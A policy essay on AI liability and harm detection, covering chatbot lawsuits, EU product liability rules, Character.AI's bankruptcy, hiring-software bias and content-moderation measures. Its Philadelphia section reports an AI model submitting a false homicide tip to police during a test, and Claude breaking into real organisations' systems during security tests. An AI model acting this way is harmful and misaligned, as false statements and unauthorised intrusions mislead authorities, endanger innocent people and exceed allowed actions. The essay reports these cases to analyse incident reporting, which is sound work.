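Most of the victims in these cases used the chatbot themselves. Bystanders have the added difficulty of showing that the developer owed them any duty. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

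American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), for example, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. A chatbot user may confide as much as a patient does, but a therapist has training and perhaps 30 patients, while OpenAI has more than a billion users.

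The developer's duty should depend on what the chatbot did. If it only answered ordinary questions, a duty to warn would require the developer to search private conversations for signs of violence and report people to the police, which would produce false alarms because real threats are rare. If the chatbot encouraged the attack, the complaint is about the company's own product, and the developer could have prevented that encouragement without identifying the gunman or calling anyone. A law could reasonably require developers to prevent their chatbots from encouraging violence without imposing a duty to warn.

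### The EU's new directive

Directive 2024/2853 makes it easier to prove a case against an AI company in Europe. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. In May 2026, Michot and Kristensen still described national laws as pending in *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, its residents are worse off, because a directive doesn't normally bind private companies until national law puts it into effect.

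Suppose a girl in Lyon becomes severely depressed after months of using a companion app. A small Texas firm makes the app using a model from a larger American developer. Her parents must first show that the app is a product. This should be easier than it was for Garcia because the directive expressly covers software and AI systems. But its recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, and the firm may argue that a conversation is information too. The parents would do better to base their claim on the missing age check or the way the software rewards long conversations than on particular sentences in the app's replies.

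The parents can sue the app's maker and, if a defect in the model made the app defective, the model's developer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. Because both companies are outside the EU, the parents can also sue an importer or an authorised representative. If no such company exists in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it can name one, or its own supplier, within a month. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into its product is still liable for the software's defects.

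A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. People seeking compensation don't have to prove carelessness. Courts must consider any ability the product has to learn after release, so a developer can't assume that someone else is responsible for changes in the system's behaviour.

The parents probably have the girl's saved conversations but not the firm's test results. If their evidence makes the claim plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose what it has, within limits that protect trade secrets and prevent speculative searches. The court can also require the firm to present technical material in an understandable form. These powers help only families who already suspect that the app caused harm.

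Courts must presume a defect in three situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against the harm in question.
- The harm results from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

The second presumption links liability to prevention duties, because breaching a safety requirement in the AI Act can help the victim win damages. If the parents establish a defect and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the parents need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

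Product Law Perspective explains that no contract, including a company's terms of service, can exclude liability to the injured person. A company can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update under its control. Product Law Perspective presents this exception as a limit on a different defence, under which a company isn't liable for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. That defence still exists and may matter for AI models whose behaviour their developers can't fully explain.

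The parents generally have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. This rule is sensible for harms that people discover late. A separate limit ends most claims ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

The directive covers only some of the harms that AI can do: death, physical injury, damage to property, loss of private data and medically recognised psychological harm. The girl's depression should therefore qualify. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't count by themselves, so a rejected job applicant and the illustrator who loses sales have no claim under the directive. Ruth would have one only if the fake nude made her ill.

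The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap by helping people bring fault-based claims under national law, including claims for discrimination. It would have mattered most to people whose harms the product directive does not cover. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before the victim sued. If a company had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output, but the victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

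### Character.AI runs out of money

These rules help a claimant only if the defendant can pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy but were probably not the main cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. The bankruptcy is poor evidence that liability destroys AI companies, but it shows how little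 money may be left for the people they harm.

Disney bid $20 million at auction and won a licence to some of the company's technology, along with some of its legal claims. An entity called Smirks and Pangs won the app and its AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that bid is cash. A court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. If it approves them, they will bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debt even without counting any new injury claims.

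An invented example shows the effect on the incentive. Suppose a bankrupt company has $35 million left after the costs of the bankruptcy. It owes ordinary creditors $50 million and injured families $150 million in court awards. If all of them rank equally, they get 17.5 cents on the dollar, and the families receive $26.25 million. If the company had done twice as much harm and the awards came to $300 million, everyone would get 10 cents on the dollar and the families would receive $30 million. The extra $3.75 million would come from the other creditors. The owners would pay nothing for the additional harm because they had already lost their whole investment.

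In a real bankruptcy, insurance may pay some claims, and secured lenders are paid first. The court also sets a deadline for claims, so a family that discovers the harm afterwards may get nothing. Some of the evidence is at risk too. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. opposed a bankrupt chatbot startup's sale of its users' data. They say that 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The company has since said that no under-18 accounts will go to the buyer. Withholding those accounts protects children's privacy, but the conversations in them may be the only proof of what happened to some of the children. A legislature could require a failed company to leave such records with a court-appointed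 custodian.

According to a Wired report described in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026), Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could buy its technology without the lawsuits. Buyers in a bankruptcy sale can usually take assets free of old claims. This tends to raise the price, which helps creditors, including injured families. It also lets founders build a harmful product without greatly lowering the technology's sale price. If buyers took on the claims, founders would have more reason to be careful, but there might be no buyer and even less money for victims.

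Investors can also take their money out of a company well before it fails. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. The deal bought out the start-up's investors, so they no longer stood to lose money from a jury award by the time the company filed for bankruptcy.

Google's presence in the lawsuits partly solved the problem. Garcia's claims against Google survived in 2025 because she alleged that it had supplied part of the product and assisted the start-up, and Google could afford to settle. Compulsory insurance would help where there is no rich partner. An insurer that expected to pay for injuries would charge more for a chatbot without age checks, so even a start-up with no assets would bear some of the cost through its monthly premiums. The EU directive lets member states compensate victims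 of insolvent companies from special schemes, but these schemes don't make companies more careful unless risky companies pay more into them.

### Duty-of-care bills

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted on 30 November that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them. The advocacy group wants Congress to impose a duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors when they design and run a chatbot. Companies would also have to test it for children's safety and publish the results.

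The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people and attorneys general sue developers for unreasonable designs or inadequate warnings. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would instead require age checks and forbid AI companions for minors. That leaves less room for argument about what is reasonable, but it would also keep teenagers from using a well-designed companion. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

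California already has a narrower law, SB 243, which since January 2026 has required companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites this test and argues that mandatory risk assessments would probably have caught the problem before release. That is plausible, since Common Sense Media found it without access to private conversations. But a company can find a fault and release the product anyway, so a duty to assess risks must also require the company to act on the results.

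Who has to find the harm under a "duty of care" depends on who can enforce the duty and when. If only injured users can enforce it, it is ordinary liability with a clearer standard, and families must still notice and prove what happened. If a regulator can demand test results and penalise a company before anyone dies, it becomes a duty to prevent harm. Publishing test results helps in both cases, because parents can read them before an injury and lawyers can use them afterwards.

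The main objection is that a vague duty could make chatbots refuse to discuss suicide at all. A teenager who has told nobody else would then lose a conversation that might have led to help. A bill could reduce this risk by requiring tests that count both unhelpful refusals and dangerous answers as failures.

### Does liability improve safety?

Polinsky and Shavell, who proposed the damages multiplier, doubt that product liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they argued that customers avoid products with a bad safety record and regulators already require many precautions, so lawsuits may add little to safety. They cited studies of private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that found no clear safety improvement from greater liability. Legal and administrative costs also take up a large part of what defendants pay,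 and many victims already have insurance.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They thought that evidence from three products was far too thin to support such a broad conclusion, and that Polinsky and Shavell expected too much of markets and regulators. They also objected to treating compensation as a kind of insurance, because a lawsuit lets an injured person hold the company responsible and a payment from a health insurer doesn't.

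The first objection is strong, but failing to prove that liability has no effect doesn't prove that it has a large one. For chatbots, the better reply to Polinsky and Shavell is that their case against liability depends on informed customers and effective regulation. Parents can't see most of their children's conversations, bystanders aren't customers at all, and American regulation of chatbots is thin. Lawsuits are therefore more necessary for chatbots than for cars, which regulators test and buyers can compare.

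### Does it deter invention?

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their spending on research. Liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by about 15% at the average level of liability, but lowered it at very high levels. Moderate liability can reward a company for inventing a safer product, but extreme liability may cause it to leave the market.

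Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found both effects in medical devices. Their *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) compared American states before and after they limited doctors' malpractice liability. Medical device patenting fell significantly after the limits, mainly among inventors in the same states, and most in fields where patients often sue. One likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that make mistakes less likely, so protecting doctors from lawsuits reduces demand for safer devices.

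Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found that liability can also have a large negative effect on innovation. Vitek made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of Teflon, supplied by DuPont. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed suppliers further, and several large ones stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

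Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. Changes that affected the whole industry should appear in both groups, so the difference in how the two groups changed estimates the effect of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' own polymer patenting didn't fall significantly. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such lawsuits.

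Patents are an imperfect measure, because some of the missing inventions may have been useless or dangerous. The episode was extreme, since suppliers faced enormous claims over a tiny part of their business. But AI has a similar supply chain. A large developer may earn very little from licensing its model to a small companion app, and if the app's maker goes out of business after a child's death, the family will sue the developer. The developer may then refuse to supply any companion app, including careful ones.

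Unlike DuPont, which could do little about how Vitek designed a jaw implant, an AI developer can train its model to respond safely to suicidal users and refuse to supply it to apps that remove the safeguards. This supports making model developers liable for harms they could have reduced in these ways, while app makers remain responsible for their own choices, such as whether to admit children.

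## Harms that the people affected cannot see

A bereaved family may take months to connect a death with a chatbot, but they know that something terrible has happened. A job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software may never learn that anything went wrong, because she gets the same polite refusal she would get if the employer had preferred another candidate.

Suppose an employer's software screens 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 who are 40 or older, and the two groups are equally qualified. The software passes 200 of the younger applicants (20%) and 120 of the older ones (12%). Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. The older applicants' rate is 60% of the younger applicants' rate.

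At the younger group's rate, 200 older applicants would have passed, so 80 people missed an interview because of the bias. But the software rejected 880 older applicants, and the rates don't show which 80 would otherwise have passed. Each of the 880 has about a 9% chance of being one of those 80. A reporting rule works only if somebody reports the harm, and none of these people has good grounds for thinking that the software harmed them.

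Comparing results with friends doesn't help applicants much. If ten older applicants each apply once, there is a 28% chance that the biased software rejects all of them. Fair software would do the same 11% of the time, so ten rejections are weak evidence of bias. Small employers have a similar problem. With 50 applicants in each group, the same rates would mean that ten pass in one group and six in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. A company that supplies the software to hundreds of employers can pool their results and find the gap far more easily than any applicant can.

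### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications. He alleges that its AI tools screened out applicants because of their race, age or disability. Four other people over 40 joined him, saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and been rejected almost every time without an interview. Few people apply often enough through one company's software to notice such a pattern.

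In May 2025 a federal judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is low and that the group could include millions of people. People had to opt in to join. According to KCCR, they could do so until 7 March 2026 if they had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were at least 40 when they applied.

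Applicants usually can't tell whether an employer had switched on Workday's AI features. Under a procedure proposed in the court file, an administrator would check this for each person. Each employer would also learn the names of its applicants who joined the lawsuit, which might discourage people who are still looking for work from joining.

Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, which is when a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had already taken that view, but that Workday lost at least part of its argument. The older people's organisation AARP told the court that the question affects millions of older adults (Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). Without disparate-impact claims,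 applicants would have to prove that a company meant to discriminate, and a difference in selection rates rarely proves that by itself.

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminates. The case shows that a lawsuit can bring scattered applicants together, but it took nearly three years just to invite them to join.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for racial and gender bias every year, whether or not anyone has sued. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. The audits don't have to cover age, so they could miss the age bias that Mobley alleges.

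In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, because it gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. An applicant can't tell whether an employer without a report uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law.

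Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above four-fifths. This may be because the tools were fair, or because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit report up to early November 2024 and found only 44.

City officials did little better than the students. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA reports that officials had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Complaints were not a good substitute for inspections, since the city's helpline misrouted 75% of calls about hiring tools, according to the compliance company GLACIS. Officials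 also struggled to identify violations when employers hadn't disclosed that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

New York required employers to check for bias, but relied largely on applicants to notice when an employer hadn't done so. The city has since promised to start its own investigations. It could make them easier by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses software to help screen applicants, even if the answer is no. Inspectors could then find missing declarations without waiting for a complaint, and employers could no longer decide privately whether they use such software.

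### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Even an organisation that deals directly with an AI system may not realise that it is doing so. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages during an automated test. It reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields blank. Its instructions prohibited it from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

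The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and informed the police on 7 October. Anthropic says it informed them on 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

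Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for this tip, but a more convincing one might have led a detective to question an innocent person, and neither of them would have had reason to suspect that an AI system was involved. A law requiring AI agents to identify themselves when they submit a form would help the recipient trace a false statement, but not recognise that it was false.

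Finding such behaviour is also difficult for the developer. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models did) and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) says this scan missed some relevant transcripts. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious.

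Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the Philadelphia tip. A search for break-ins can easily miss a false statement on a public form. The fourth break-in also suggests that an outside review can help before it begins, because the company has to gather its records. However, one case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### What developers must report

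Several laws require AI companies to report certain incidents to the government. Under the EU's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, must report serious incidents. A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

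The White House accord of September 2026 relies on auditors instead of incident reports. It is voluntary, though ABC News reported that President Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who reads it | In force in early December 2026? |
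|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after the company becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | National regulators | Not in practice for hiring software, whose high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
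| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Yes, since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in an emergency | Yes, since January 2026 |
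| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one happened | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Nothing; it promises audits | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | The auditors and the company, with no legal right for anyone else | Signed, but voluntary |

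The Philadelphia tip injured nobody, so it probably wouldn't have triggered a report under any of these laws. Even if it had, a deadline would have made little difference, because the limits run from when the company learns of an incident or has reason to believe one happened. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. That would have met a 15-day limit, and a 72-hour limit would have cut only six days from the total of 81.

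Only the EU's list of reportable incidents covers biased hiring. European law forbids age discrimination in recruitment, so biased software could cause a reportable breach of fundamental rights. But the maker has to report the breach only after establishing that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A maker that never compares selection rates across age groups may never establish this. The American laws are meant for disasters and would not require a report even if a tool unfairly rejected a million people.

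A duty to report harms therefore works only if companies must also look for them, which requires records. The AI Act will generally require companies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. Even four years would not cover everyone in Mobley's case, because some in the group applied for jobs more than five years before the deadline to join the case.

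Secrecy also makes incident reports less useful to the people affected. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and, from 2027, will publish only an anonymised annual summary. That protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but those affected might not learn of an incident the state knows about. A legislature could keep reports confidential and still require companies to notify any affected parties they can identify, as Anthropic did in Philadelphia.

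### When a search creates evidence

A company that looks for harm may produce the best evidence against itself. Hosts that check uploads face a similar problem under copyright rules that tie liability to knowledge, but the problem is worse with hiring software because the victims may have no other evidence.

Suppose a software company thinks there is a one in four chance that its tool is biased. If it is, rejected applicants could claim $20 million for past harm. They have only a 2% chance of proving their case without the company's help, but a 30% chance if they obtain an internal study that found the bias. Such a study would cost $50,000.

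| | No study | Study that applicants can use | Study that they cannot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the study | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance that applicants win if the tool is biased | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Expected damages | $100,000 | $1,500,000 | $100,000 |
| Company's expected cost | $100,000 | $1,550,000 | $150,000 |

The study leaves the company $1.45 million worse off if applicants can use it and $50,000 worse off if they can't. Protecting the study therefore removes most of the loss but doesn't give the company a reason to run it. The example leaves out future claims that the company could avoid by fixing the tool, and customers who might prefer tested software. For some companies, those benefits would be enough to justify the study.

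Protection also makes a mandatory search easier to enforce. If the regulator catches one in ten companies that skip the study and applicants can use the results, the fine must exceed $14.5 million to change this company's decision. With protection, a fine above $500,000 would be enough. However, applicants would lose their best evidence of past harm.

### Four ways to get the harm found

A **mandatory search** is the most direct answer, but a company can comply by running a badly designed test. The company might group all applicants over 40 together and miss a bias that affects only those over 60, or test the software on invented applicants who don't resemble real ones. A rule should therefore specify which groups to compare and require results from real applicants where enough exist. Outside auditors help only if they have access to those results. A company that chooses and pays its own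 auditor can pick a lenient one, so a regulator could assign the auditors or repeat a sample of their work.

Other fields already **protect honest reports**. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. Massachusetts gives employers a defence against pay-discrimination claims if they have reviewed their own pay in good faith within the past three years and made reasonable progress in closing any gaps. The progress requirement is important because a company that finds bias and keeps selling the same tool shouldn't get the protection.

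Drafters could also protect the company's analysis but let applicants obtain the underlying selection data through a court order. That would let more victims pursue their claims, though it would bring back some of the company's reluctance to look for harms. That reluctance matters less if the company is required to search.

**Outside flaw reporting** relies on people who don't work for the company to find faults in its AI systems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that these researchers often have no clear place to report what they find and may lose their accounts or be sued. It proposes a standard report form, disclosure programmes that protect researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared centre that passes reports to every company affected, since the same fault often appears in several companies' models.

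Outsiders can find group differences if they can run enough tests. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago nearly 5,000 invented CVs with names that sounded either white or Black. CVs with white-sounding names got about 50% more replies. Researchers could test hiring software the same way, using pairs of applications that differ only in age, but most employers forbid false applications and might reject them as spam. A law could require software companies to offer approved researchers a test version. Even then, researchers couldn't have found the Philadelphia tip, because only Anthropic had the transcripts of its internal test.

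**Whistleblower protection** helps when someone inside a company has found a harm and managers won't act. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of that law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who discovers that hiring software rejects older people would have to rely on a different law, such as California's general protection for employees who report illegal conduct. Whistleblower protection works best alongside a duty to search for harms, because employees can reveal only what somebody in the company knows, and there may be nothing to reveal if the company avoids studying its software's effects.

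### What drug safety suggests

Medicine has relied on voluntary reports of side effects for decades. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the reactions researchers found, for example by examining patients' records, with those that reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Even in 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

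Many of the people who could have reported those reactions were doctors, who had medical training, access to the patient and an official place to send reports. Rejected job applicants have none of these advantages, so they are unlikely to report a larger share. The 94% figure is a median of drug-reaction studies that used different methods, so it is neither an estimate for AI harms nor the share of all drug reactions that went unreported.

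A low reporting rate can also be enough to reveal some harms. If a drug causes 1,000 cases of a rare and distinctive condition, 60 reports may quickly alert a regulator. If it causes 1,000 extra heart attacks, 60 reports may go unnoticed because many heart attacks would have happened anyway. Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004, caused harm that was hard to notice for this reason. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier et al., 2005) reports the results of the trial that led to the withdrawal. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 of 1,287 patients taking the drug and 26 of 1,299 taking a placebo. A doctor treating one of the 46 couldn't have known whether Vioxx was responsible, but comparing the two groups showed that the drug nearly doubled the risk.

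Biased hiring is more like the heart attacks than the rare condition, since rejection is common and has many causes. AI companies can look for harm more easily than drug makers can, because hiring software can record every decision it makes, while a drug company doesn't see what happens to each patient. But it is harder for AI companies to establish the cause. The Vioxx trial assigned patients to the drug at random, so the two groups were otherwise alike on average. Older and younger applicants may differ in experience or in the jobs they apply for, so a gap in their selection rates is a reason to investigate the software but doesn't prove that it discriminates.

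## Measuring whether reporting or prevention works

Nobody has a complete count of the abusive posts on a social network or the harmful answers from a chatbot, so regulators must judge companies by partial measures, most of which the companies calculate themselves. Social networks have published such figures for years, and one of the largest has moved from searching for abuse towards waiting for reports. The networks' records are the best available evidence on which approach works.

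### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Views of rule-breaking material ÷ all views | Who sees the material, and how badly it hurts them |
| Proactive rate | Removals before any report ÷ all removals | Everything the platform never removes |
| Time to removal | Time from posting to removal | Material that stays up, and views in the meantime |
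| Share of blocks that are correct (precision) | Correct removals ÷ all removals | Harmful material left up |
| Share of harm caught (recall) | Harmful items removed ÷ all harmful items | Harmless items removed |
| Appeals upheld | Successful appeals ÷ all appeals | Mistakes that nobody appeals |

The proactive rate is the easiest to misread. Suppose users post 1,000 abusive messages in a month. The platform's software finds and removes 97 of them, the platform removes three more after users report them, and nobody notices the other 900. The proactive rate is 97%, and precision is 100% because every removal was correct, but the platform has removed only a tenth of the abusive messages.

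If the platform then made its reporting form easier to find, users might report 303 messages instead of three. The share caught would rise to 40%, while the proactive rate would fall to 24%. Hiding the form altogether would raise the proactive rate to 100%. A law that rewarded a high rate would therefore discourage platforms from helping victims to report. Meta acknowledges in *Proactive rate*, its explanation of how it calculates the figure, that the rate doesn't count violations the company fails to detect.

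Facebook's record on hate speech shows how much the share of removed posts that a platform finds itself can differ from the share of all hateful posts that it removes. In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook's software found 95% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*. Leaked documents indicate that in 2021 Facebook removed only about 5% of the hateful content on the site. Both figures can be right, since out of 2,000 hateful posts, Facebook could remove 100 and find 95 of those itself.

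In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured from outside the company what share of hateful tweets Twitter caught. They collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022 and had native speakers label a sample of 540,000. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The 20% that had gone probably overstates what Twitter caught, because people delete their own tweets and hateful tweets disappeared only slightly more often than others. Twitter also changed owners during those five months, so the result doesn't describe one management's policy.

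Tonneau and colleagues don't think the technology was the main obstacle. Software was poor at deciding which tweets were hateful but good at ranking them, so people could review the worst-scoring ones first. In a simulation, preventing 80% of the exposure to English-language hate cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. It used early likes and replies as a stand-in for views, so the cost is a rough estimate.

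Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, called prevalence the most important measure because it measures what people see (*Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, 2021). He put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000. A company estimates prevalence by labelling a random sample of views, which must be very large to detect small changes. To tell 0.065% from 0.075% with reasonable confidence, reviewers would have to label at least half a million views in each period.

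Prevalence is also an average over everyone. If 100,000 people saw Ruth's fake nude on a network with ten billion views a month, prevalence would rise by 0.001 percentage points. No regulator would notice the change, even though Ruth might have lost her job because of the picture.

### Two trials on Nextdoor

The neighbourhood network Nextdoor has tested both approaches in randomised trials of 100,000 users each. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analyses the results. In 2022 Nextdoor hid a comment only after somebody had reported it and software had scored it as likely to break the rules. People with this filter saw 12% fewer offensive comments than people without it. The effect was probably this small because most people who would ever see a comment had seen it before the report arrived. One comment in 50 took more than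 a week to hide.

In a trial that began in November 2023, software scored each post and comment almost as soon as someone wrote it. With this filter, views were 95% lower for offensive posts and about 70% lower for offensive comments.

The gap between 12% and 95% exaggerates the advantage of searching. The trials covered different countries and different parts of the site, and they defined "offensive" differently. In the later trial, a post counted as offensive if the software gave it a toxicity score of at least 0.70, the same score at which the filter hid posts. The 95% therefore measures how reliably the filter hid what Nextdoor had set it to hide, not what share of hurtful posts the software recognised or how many harmless ones it hid. The earlier trial counted only comments that somebody had reported, so it missed any hurtful ones that nobody reported. The finding about delay is more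 reliable, because a system that waits for a report can't act until at least one person has seen the comment.

Neither filter changed how much offensive material people wrote. Nextdoor didn't tell people that it had hidden their posts, so they had no reason to stop. Grüning and Katsaros suggest combining filters with notices to the people whose posts are hidden. They cite earlier work on Facebook in which removing comments and notifying the people who wrote them reduced later offences, but hiding comments without notice did not.

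### Meta's change of January 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provides the closest thing to a full-scale test. In January 2025 it announced that it would keep searching for illegal material and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, but would rely more on users' reports for less severe violations. It also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, and began requiring more certainty before removing content.

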